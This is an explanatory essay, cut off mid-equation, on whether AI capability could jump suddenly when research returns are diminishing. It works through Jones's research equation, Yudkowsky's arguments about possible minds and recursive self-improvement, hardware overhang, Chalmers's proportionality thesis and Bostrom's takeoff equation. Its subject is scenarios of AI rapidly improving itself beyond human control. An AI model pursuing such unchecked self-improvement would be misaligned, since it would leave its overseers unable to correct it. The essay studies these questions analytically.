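# Sudden AI takeoff and slowing research: can AI capability jump when discoveries are getting harder?

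## What a sudden takeoff is and what slowing research means

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some writers expect it to begin abruptly and be short. They argue that a new kind of mind could work far better than a human brain, or that an AI good enough at research could improve AI itself. Critics point out that, in research generally, each researcher adds a smaller percentage to a field as it matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If discoveries keep getting harder, it is not obvious how AI could leap ahead by making more of them.

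The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for a leap in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) but dispute that an explosion is certain. In their models, it may not happen, either because ideas become harder to find or because the feedback runs into a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however plentiful the others become.

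An intelligence explosion, in the sense most useful here, is self-improvement that accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. They add that an acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then stop, because the strength of the feedback may change as the technology improves.

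### A jump, a steep climb and growth that feeds itself

"Sudden takeoff" combines at least three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI capability will jump, with a gain that breaks sharply from the earlier trend (a *discontinuity*). The second is that capability will rise very fast along an unbroken curve. The third concerns the mechanism and holds that AI will drive its own improvement.

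An imaginary program that designs drugs shows how each of these can happen without the others. Suppose the program gets 2 percent better every year for twenty years, triples in quality overnight after someone finds a new method, and then goes back to 2 percent a year. That is a jump with no steep climb before or after it, and the program played no part in its own improvement. Suppose instead that the program doubles in quality every three months because its owner keeps hiring engineers. The climb is steep, but there is no jump and no feedback. Finally, suppose the program does a little of the work of improving itself, so that its growth rate rises from 2 percent a year to 2.1 percent over a decade. Growth is feeding itself and accelerating, but too slightly for most people to notice.

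Real cases are messier, but they divide along similar lines. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats the first aeroplanes as a jump, because the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession on a problem few other people were working on. Guns improved without a jump, even though their progress sped up dramatically during the industrial revolution. Human population growth fed itself for much of history. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes how more people meant more farmers and more ideas about farming, which allowed the next doubling of the population to come sooner.

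Whether growth looks like a jump or a steep curve depends partly on the time span being viewed. On a graph of world economic output over 10,000 years, the industrial revolution looks sudden. Yet the whole series roughly fits one hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* follows the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in counting such a curve as continuous, however steep it gets. It counts progress as discontinuous only if there is a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden step either in capability or in the rate at which capability improves.

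AI self-improvement could happen with or without a sudden jump in capability. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI research done by AI could produce extremely fast progress. They state that their analysis does not require a discontinuous jump, because ordinary improvements feed back into the process that makes them. A jump from self-improvement would require a further premise, for instance that the ability to self-improve arrives all at once.

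### Research productivity

"Research is slowing down" can mean that a technology is improving more slowly or that the same improvement takes more research. Bloom and colleagues define *research productivity* as the percentage improvement in a technology divided by the research effort that went into it. If ten researchers improve a battery by 5 percent in a year, their productivity is half a percentage point each. If twenty researchers later improve it by another 5 percent in a year, productivity has halved, even though the battery is improving as fast as before.

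Under this definition, a team that adds the same absolute amount every year has falling productivity, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Whether research appears to be slowing also depends on how progress is measured. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that it may be unclear whether to use a score, its logarithm or its exponential. Suppose a team of constant size adds 50 points a year to a program's test score. The percentage gain in the score falls every year. But if every 50 points also halves the computing power the program needs for the same job, its efficiency doubles every year, and by that measure the team's productivity has not fallen. Economists usually measure progress in AI software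 by efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, define the level of the technology as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given ability, so halving the computing power doubles the level.

### The standard equation

The usual way to put diminishing returns into numbers goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models, including one that Paul Romer published in 1990, implied that a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradict the link those models draw between the scale of research and growth, and he modified Romer's model to fit the data. In the notation now common in work on AI, the equation is

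dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the technology level, or how good the technology is, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. (The full equation has a constant in front, which a suitable choice of units turns into 1.)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress at that moment. If λ = 0.5, twice the effort yields only about 1.4 times the progress, because the extra researchers partly duplicate what others are doing. Economists do not agree on the right value. Bloom and colleagues take λ = 1 as their benchmark and check that their results still hold at λ = 0.75. They also suggest that a field wastes more effort when it tries to double its research within a year than when it expands gradually.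 This matters for AI because research effort there could grow very quickly.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast discoveries get harder as the technology improves. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two forces that pull against each other. Past discoveries help with new ones, as when a better microscope speeds up biology. But researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, much as the fish in a pond become harder to catch when few remain. β captures the net effect:

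- At β = 0, a constant effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement, as in Romer's model.
- Between 0 and 1, the absolute steps get bigger as the technology improves, but not by enough to keep the percentage up.
- At β = 1, the two forces cancel and the steps stay the same size.
- Above 1, even the absolute steps shrink.

The ratio λ/β, which economists write as *r* and call the returns to research, combines the two exponents. Eth and Davidson describe r as the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ = 1, the equation makes A^β rise in proportion to cumulative effort, once that total is large compared with the starting point. Doubling the total therefore doubles A^β, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so A doubles 1/β times. An r of 2 means that doubling all the research ever done on a technology makes it four times as good, while an r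 of 0.5 makes it only about 1.4 times as good. The value of r also helps determine whether progress speeds up or slows down when AI does its own research.

### What happens when effort stays fixed, and when it grows

If λ = 1 and β = 1, the term A^(1−β) equals 1 and the equation becomes dA/dt = R. With effort fixed at 10 units a year, a technology that starts at level 100 rises to 110, then 120, then 130. These are gains of 10%, 9.1% and 8.3%. The technology takes ten years to reach 200, another twenty to reach 400 and another forty to reach 800. By then it is eight times as good as it was at the start, even though research productivity has fallen by a factor of eight.

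The project must increase its effort by 10 percent a year to keep the technology growing at 10 percent a year. In the second year the technology must gain 11 points, so the project needs 11 units of effort, and 12.1 units in the third. After twenty years the level is about 673, compared with 300 under fixed effort, and the project needs nearly seven times its initial effort.

Dividing the equation by A gives the technology's percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β. For that fraction to stay constant, its top and bottom must grow at the same rate, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of the technology. Effort must therefore grow at the technology's growth rate divided by r. The table shows this for a few values.

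| λ | β | r | With fixed effort, each doubling takes ... as long as the last | For steady percentage growth, each doubling of the technology needs ... the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

With effort fixed, only β affects how much longer each doubling takes than the last, which is why the second and fourth rows agree there. When effort has to grow, duplication also increases the effort needed.

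Jones concluded from this arithmetic that if people do all the research, and a constant share of the workforce goes into it, research effort can grow in the long run only as fast as the population. The technology's long-run growth rate therefore depends on population growth. Moving more workers into research raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. AI researchers would weaken this dependence, since a company can make more of them without waiting for the population to grow. The equation treats R the same way whether people or AI supply it. So even when the yield per unit of effort is falling, progress can slow, hold steady or accelerate, depending on how effort changes.

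### Diminishing returns are not a ceiling

In the worked example the technology never stops improving. Other technologies reach a limit, as propeller aircraft did with speed. Their progress is usually drawn as an *S-curve*, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off near a maximum. The two patterns are easy to confuse because both involve diminishing returns, but they support different forecasts. With a positive β, each further doubling is harder but still possible, while an S-curve allows no improvement past its limit. We can tell little from a technology's early growth about where that limit lies.

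*Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on shrinking returns to science, calls the S-curve view one of the most plausible reasons to doubt a technological singularity. It also points out that total output does not have to fall when returns decline. World population grew by a factor of about 3.75 during the twentieth century, so even if scientists in 2000 were half as productive as those in 1900 and made up the same share of the population, their total output would still have been over 1.8 times as great. One technology can also improve rapidly for a time during an overall slowdown. According to the notes, AI could be "an entirely new S-curve", which would level off only in a world very different from the present one. This possibility is hard to test in advance because the productivity of human researchers is evidence about the curve they are already on.

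There are three broad positions on these questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued in 2008 that a jump is likely, because self-improvement would change the process that produces improvements and because the gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests a threshold in general intelligence. Critics who point to diminishing returns reply that the remaining problems will get harder about as fast as AI adds to the effort of solving them, so no explosion will follow. Christiano expects a steep but continuous rise, in which very powerful AI transforms the economy some years before incredibly powerful AI arrives.

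## The argument from the range of possible minds

AI capability could jump without research in general speeding up, if someone found a design for a thinking system that worked far better than earlier ones. Yudkowsky expects this, and his argument starts from how many designs for thinking systems are possible and how few of them evolution has tried.

People often confuse this idea with the view that all technology is accelerating. Yudkowsky separates them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (MIRI 2007), an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One school, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change reinforces itself and follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Another, to which he assigns Good and himself, notes that human intelligence has produced all technology so far. If technology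 can produce better minds, the source of progress changes and the old curves are no longer reliable. (He also describes a school around the writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that nobody can predict a world containing minds smarter than our own.) The strong versions of these views conflict, since extending today's chip trends to 2099 assumes that smarter minds would not change them.

A fall in research productivity counts directly against Kurzweil's view, which extrapolates from past research. It is weaker evidence about what research would be like once a different kind of mind was doing it. Leaving aside the feedback that would come from AI improving itself, the argument for a jump runs as follows:

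1. Human brains occupy one small region of the *space of possible minds*, which contains every way of building a thinking system.
2. Evolution built those brains under tight limits. They have little energy to run on, they must fit through the birth canal, their neurons are slow, and nobody can copy or edit them.
3. Designs free of those limits could think far better than people do.
4. A research programme can reach such a design from existing AI in a few steps.

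If all four premises hold, AI could suddenly surpass humans while ordinary research continues at its usual pace. Yudkowsky does not number his premises this way, but they draw on ideas found throughout his work. Yudkowsky (2002) already described several "fundamental advantages" that other possible minds might have over evolved ones.

### A dot on a large map

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. An ellipse around the dot contains smarter minds that we would still recognise as people, and a wider region around the ellipse contains whatever those minds might grow into. Everything else lies outside that region, including most of the AIs that someone could in principle build. Yudkowsky writes that two AIs might be less similar to each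 other than you are to a petunia.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many minds.

Few people dispute that the space of possible minds is large, but one of Yudkowsky's arguments for it is poor. He notes that humans and petunias share a molecular machine called ATP synthase, which has barely changed in two billion years. A commenter on his essay replied that ATP synthase is only a building block. *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like the menu than like a Russian novel.

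Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim that every one of them has some property has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has it has just as many chances to be true. So some design is very probably far better at science than we are. But there are also enormous numbers of useless designs, and we can't tell from the size of the space how common the good ones are or whether anyone could find one.

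Yudkowsky himself concluded that we should resist generalising about all minds. That warning applies equally to assuming that an AI researcher would face the same diminishing returns as a human one and to assuming that it would escape them merely because it is artificial.

### What evolution had to work with

The premise about evolution's limits is easier to check. The simplest limit to quantify is the slowness of neurons, although Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects an AI to gain more from better algorithms than from speed. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons work side by side. A computer processor of 2013 could do about 10^14 steps in a row in a day. That is about a hundred times the number of sentences in a conversation that had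 run without a break for the past 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds.

Human brains are also hard to combine. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by majority vote. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that if the players had been AIs, the strongest could have copied their skill into all the others. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and concedes that this substantially weakens the example.

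Skull size is a less convincing limit, because evolution could probably have made human brains somewhat bigger if there had been much pressure to do so. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

Evolution is also a clumsy way to search for designs. It has to reach each one through a series of small changes that are useful at every step, which is probably why freely rotating wheels almost never appear in living things. An engineer can hold a whole design in mind and change several parts at once. Even useful mutations often disappear. One that gives its bearers 3 percent more offspring than average has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole species, and if it does spread, it takes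 about 875 generations in a population of half a million.

So it would be surprising if human brains were close to the best possible design. But a mind without these limits would not necessarily be better at everything. Faster thinking, for example, is of little use to a researcher who has to wait for results. Yudkowsky himself remarks that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed might just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme, because progress there is limited almost entirely by thought.

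Another argument is that a mind could be faster than ours but could not understand anything we can't. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) imagines a theorem to this effect, according to which any mind at the human level can think any thinkable thought. The idea resembles a real result in computer science: any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that simulating a mind is different from having its abilities. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, with unlimited time and paper, work through a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. That person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

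A reader might find this reply convincing but object that it only shows that more understanding is possible. Chess gives a measure of how much more, in one narrow field. Kasparov could compete with the chess computer Deep Blue while considering a minute fraction of the positions it did, so slow neurons can be remarkably efficient. By 2013, a program running on an ordinary processor played far better than he did. Nobody has a comparable measure for science as a whole.

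### Gwern's reply to the slowdown

A critic can accept all of this and still object that finding a better kind of mind is itself research, and that research keeps getting harder. In *Scientific stagnation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen says he thinks this objection is strong but may not rule out a sudden takeoff.

Gwern's reason is that human beings have hardly been able to modify their own minds. A healthy genius today is clever in basically the same ways as a healthy genius 1,500 years ago. Computers and search engines help, but he thinks not by much. Our evidence about diminishing returns therefore comes from one kind of mind using better and better tools. This is why he thinks AI could start a new S-curve rather than just extend the human one. A takeoff could then happen even if returns have been diminishing all along and the S-curve is the right model of technology.

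In the worked example from the standard equation, with fixed effort and β = 1, a technology at level 200 needed another sixty years to reach 800. Suppose that someone instead finds a different design that starts at 800 and then improves with the same diminishing returns as the old one. The technology has skipped sixty years, even though progress was getting harder before the switch and keeps getting harder after it.

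How far a new kind of mind would escape the growing difficulty of research depends on what causes it. Gwern's notes quote the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the standard equation), who argues that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. He estimates that great scientists and inventors typically became active in research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end. AIs that could copy what other AIs had learned would avoid most of this learning time. Other economists think that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. An AI would face the same problem, although it might also notice discoveries that people had missed.

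Yudkowsky judges that science changed the world no faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. The problems may have got harder, or discoveries may have to come one after another, so that extra people can't speed them up. He grants that in either case AIs would not scale up much better than human scientists do. He prefers to blame human institutions, such as funding bureaucracies and senior scientists who never change their minds, which would not hamper a single AI expanding onto more chips. But he admits that the sociology of science is not his field, and his measure of progress is his own impression. Given Gwern's reply, we can't safely project the human slowdown onto AI. But to expect AI progress to follow a new curve, we would need some reason to think that human limitations cause most of the slowdown.

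### Hardware overhang

Gwern adds that uneven progress could make a jump larger. If most technologies improve slowly while a few improve rapidly for a time, some will get ahead of others they depend on. He gives the example of chips that keep improving rapidly until 2040 while AI software improves only gradually. Enormous computing power would then already be available when someone wrote the first program that could make proper use of it, a situation called a *hardware overhang*.

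Suppose the world has 1,000 chips and the number doubles every year. With the right software, 1,000 chips would be enough to run one AI researcher as good as a human.

1. In year 0 the chips are there, but nobody knows how to write the software.
2. After ten years the world has 1,024,000 chips. Existing programs still can't do a researcher's work, however many chips they run on.
3. Someone finds the right software. There are now enough chips to run 1,024 copies of the AI researcher at once.

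If the discovery had come in year 0, the world would have started with one AI researcher and taken ten years to reach 1,024. Because the software was delayed, the number jumps to 1,024 at once.

The example makes the jump look simpler than it would be. The copies would partly duplicate each other's work, so if λ were 0.5, 1,024 of them would make progress at 32 times the speed of one. Their owner would also have to obtain chips that other people were using. The overhang would be smaller if the program that made the breakthrough already needed a large share of the world's chips. Yudkowsky can't rule this out, because an AI built by a large organisation might run slowly on huge amounts of hardware from the start, with little left to expand onto. He notes, however, that such an AI would probably have inefficient software, which would leave more to gain by improving it.

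Software could also get ahead of chips, in which case Gwern expects an arms race to assemble enough computing power to run the software. If the two advance together, as Kurzweil expects, the first capable program appears at about the same time as a computer that can run it, and there is little overhang. The size of the jump thus depends on the imbalance between chips and software, and Gwern doesn't estimate how large that is likely to be.

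### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution may already have produced one such jump. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do. He thinks most of the change was in the brain's algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would probably have produced humans much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough.

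The growth of the brain is still informative. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if better algorithms had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so each improvement in the algorithms must have made extra neurons more worthwhile. Better AI software could likewise make it worthwhile to use many more chips.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign in the fossil record that intelligence got harder to improve. By his dates, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. The comparison depends on how large each step was, which he judges from brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat. He says that these "just sort of look linear" or slightly better, which is evidence against a severe slowdown but doesn't measure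 the size of the steps.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in individual brains. Humans are far more numerous and can tell each other what they know. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when language let knowledge build up from one generation to the next. A mind that already had language couldn't cross it again. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, and allows that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. But he argues that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every important threshold, and that an AI that could rewrite its own code might cross one we have never reached. He admits that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

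Christiano objects to the comparison for a different reason. He argues that chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for science or the accumulation of culture. Richard Ngo quotes the passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls this the changing selection pressures argument. A chimpanzee slightly better at physics would have had no more offspring than its neighbours. So chimpanzees are bad at physics because evolution never selected for it, and we can infer little from their failure about what a mind slightly simpler than ours could do if someone designed it for physics. Humans are also better at the tasks for which evolution did shape chimpanzees, but by a much smaller margin.

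AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage. Christiano thinks they would notice and exploit a small gain in scientific ability as soon as it appeared. AI would then be doing valuable research well before it matched human scientists, and its rise would be steep but continuous.

Yudkowsky considered shifting selection pressures five years before Christiano's 2018 essay. He accepts that evolution probably selected our ancestors more and more strongly for intelligence. If so, the gap between us and chimpanzees reflects a great deal of selection, which somewhat weakens the claim that a small change produced it. But he denies that this leaves room for steeply diminishing returns. A mutation has to bring a reasonable advantage to have much chance of spreading, so evolution would have nearly stopped if each improvement to the brain had helped far less than the last. He adds that evolution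 had time for only a limited number of changes that depend on one another, which would explain why our brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs.

These are good replies to someone who thinks that intelligence gets much harder to improve. They have little force against Christiano, who can agree that improvements were available throughout and still expect developers to find them one at a time. Yudkowsky also observes that humans were never selected for computer science, and do it with brains that evolved mostly for understanding and outwitting other people. This is a bigger problem for Christiano, because if a general ability can arise as a by-product of selection for something else, AI developers might also get one before they start aiming for it.

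Differences among humans raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Von Neumann's brain was not much larger than average, but he was far more productive than most scientists. Christiano thinks his argument still applies here, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did with chimpanzees.

Much therefore depends on what developers would overlook. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* considers it obvious that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since our ancestors underwent some. The commenter argues that what matters is whether human designers would fail to find changes like these in their AIs. A sudden jump requires a simple, powerful change that many well-funded teams have missed.

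It is also unclear whether AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the comparison to work. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the explosion in human capability is not evidence that a similar one will happen during AI training. One reason for doubt is that animals pass on very little of what they learn through their genes. Culture gave humans a second way to pass on knowledge, which let it accumulate in a way that had barely been possible before. Today's AI systems have no obvious equivalent of that earlier limit on passing on knowledge, so they may not see a similar jump from overcoming one.

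### How far away is the better design?

The premises about evolution and the range of minds imply that a jump is possible, but not that it is likely, because they would be equally true whether the better design were three insights away or three thousand. One reader made much the same point when MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay on the design space, saying that the range of AIs that could exist may be practically boundless, but that the set people could discover in the near future is smaller.

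In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that AI might stay below human level for a long time because researchers are missing just one key idea. Once somebody found it, AI could go from below human ability to far above it without spending any time in between. The philosopher David Thorstad replies that Bostrom offers no evidence that AI is in this situation. This seems right, since it's just as easy to describe a world in which fifty ideas are missing.

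The economist Robin Hanson thinks that progress usually comes from many small ideas. His main example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the key ideas long before almost anyone else, but his team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson doubts that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the kind of progress Hanson has in mind with gears, which led to the steam engine,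 which led to the railway.

Engelbart is only one case, and he was improving tools for human minds. Yudkowsky answered that human brains did take over the world, so sudden advantages of this kind can happen. But that answer relies again on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky's own reasoning also weakens the case for a missing insight. He considers someone who predicts that engineers will need eighty years to build an AI as clever as *Homo erectus* and ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He calls this possible but says it would astonish him, because "specific complex irregularities with no observational support have low prior probability". A gap that holds AI just below human level until one idea closes it is also a specific irregularity, so the claim that it exists needs its own supporting evidence.

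That support could take several forms. Researchers might show that the failures of current AI systems come from one shared defect rather than many unrelated ones. They might find that a partial remedy brings almost no benefit. If half the remedy brought half the benefit, capability would rise gradually as people worked out the rest. Researchers would also have to show that enough chips already exist to run the improved system. A record of similar leaps in other technologies would help us estimate how often they happen when many people are working on a problem.

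*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is the most developed recent defence of the argument. It revives a scenario that was common in discussions of AI risk ten or twenty years earlier, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies the human brain in order to make AI safe. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), published that August, he argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will reach a plateau. He expects the decisive advance to come from a different kind of AI that learns more as the brain does.

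This is a more definite proposal than Bostrom's, since human brains prove that some such way of learning exists. They don't prove that it is simple, or that a small team could find it before anyone had built a useful but inferior version. Continued progress in language models would not refute Byrnes, because a better design might remain undiscovered, but it would make the jump he describes smaller. As existing systems improve, a new design has to do more to stand out from them, and those systems can give other teams more help in finding it.

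Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, return to the contrast between brains and machines in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and that people can copy a machine mind but not a human one. Both facts are much stronger evidence about how far machines could eventually surpass brains than about how abruptly that would happen.

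## The argument from self-improvement, with diminishing returns put in

If AI can do AI research, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and capability might rise very fast without anyone finding a single decisive insight. Good made this case in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one that was better still. But it doesn't follow that the new machine would be much better. If the improvements shrank fast enough, each machine could be better than the last forever without any of them ever becoming much better than the first.

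### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identifies the assumption that would fill this gap. His *proportionality thesis* holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence then compounds, and the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

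Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10 percent might lead to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Together these gains total only about 21 percent, however long the series continues. This is harsher than the diminishing returns in the standard equation, because gains that halve every time imply a ceiling.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of machines, and only for enough generations to far exceed human ability. The argument can also use a specific ability, such as programming, in place of a measure of general intelligence, provided that better programmers can build systems that program even better, and that enough skill in programming eventually brings the other abilities we care about.

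Even so, he thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle in the nature of intelligence itself, though he considers it likelier that people or machines would choose to stop. He responds briefly, suggesting that a 10 percent gain would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain well over 10 percent. He adds that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance.

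Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing is a single case from a single moment. Sceptics can agree that returns were high at some point in the history of computing and still deny that they would stay high through a long process of self-improvement. One early case can't settle that question. Turing was also working when the field was new and the easy discoveries were still available, which is when diminishing returns would be hardest to see.

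Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't fix the example, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that he was only slightly better at design than an average person. This seems the more damaging objection, because the thesis is about machines that build better builders, and in the Turing example a good builder made a machine that built nothing.

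These objections leave the thesis unproven but don't refute it, and Chalmers claims only that it has some plausibility. He also argues that even if returns to intelligence diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

### Bostrom's equation

The proportionality thesis counts generations of machines and doesn't tell us how long each generation takes. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, asks how fast the intelligence of a system rises, and writes:

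rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed for one unit of improvement. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody decides how to measure these things, but it separates two causes of a rapid rise. A lot of skilled effort may be going into the system, or the system may be easy to improve.

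Recalcitrance rises when people make the easiest improvements first, and it falls when one improvement makes others easier. Bostrom compares this with a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them. Optimization power should grow once the system can help improve itself. Bostrom calls the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself "the crossover".

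He expects a takeoff to be either moderate, lasting months or years, or fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, because he thinks recalcitrance will be low when machines reach human level. He concedes that a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, looks the most likely at first sight. The nearest precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and neither happened within months.

Thorstad accepts that some of the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe real opportunities. Engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could simplify the copy to make it run faster. They could also give an AI more to read, such as the Library of Congress, or run it on more chips. But he sees no evidence that such gains would continue for long enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited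 extent. Bostrom also suggests that general reasoning ability might suddenly become good enough for self-improvement, but Thorstad finds no more evidence for this than for the single missing insight.

### An explosion in eighteen months

Bostrom also gives an example in which a team of constant size improves a system whose intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much intelligence as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, halves each time. Recalcitrance therefore falls as 1/I.

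Now suppose that the system starts to contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence. If we choose units so that the team supplies 1 unit of effort and the system supplies I, the equation becomes

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

Here k is ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month, which is the growth rate the team achieved by itself. The clock starts at I = 1, when the system does as much of the work as the team. The solution takes a few steps:

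1. Dividing both sides by (1 + I)I and integrating gives ln(I/(1 + I)) = kt + ln(1/2), where t is the time in months.
2. Taking exponentials gives I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18).
3. The left-hand side is the system's share of all the effort, since it supplies I units out of 1 + I. The share begins at one half and grows at the old rate, doubling in 18 months.
4. Intelligence has doubled when I = 2 and the share is two thirds. This happens after 18 × log₂(4/3) months, or about 7.5.
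5. At 18 months the share reaches 1. The team is still supplying its one unit of effort, so the system can be doing all the work only if its intelligence is infinite.

Thorstad disputes the history behind this example. Bostrom describes the 18-month doubling as roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, plus improvements in software, and he assumes that roughly constant effort produced it. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth once the history is corrected.

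He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because the eighteenfold rise is in effort per *doubling* and recalcitrance is effort per *unit* of improvement. If chip capacity doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as much capacity as one in 1971, for eighteen times the effort. Each unit therefore took far less effort in 2014, though not quite as little as Bostrom assumes. In the standard equation with λ = 1, this history corresponds to a β of about 0.2, while Bostrom's example has a β of 0. Using 0.2 in his example lengthens the time to a thousandfold gain from 18 months to about 23.

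### Making each improvement harder to find

Larger values of β do more. To include rising difficulty in the example, we replace the last I with I^(1−β):

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I^(1−β)

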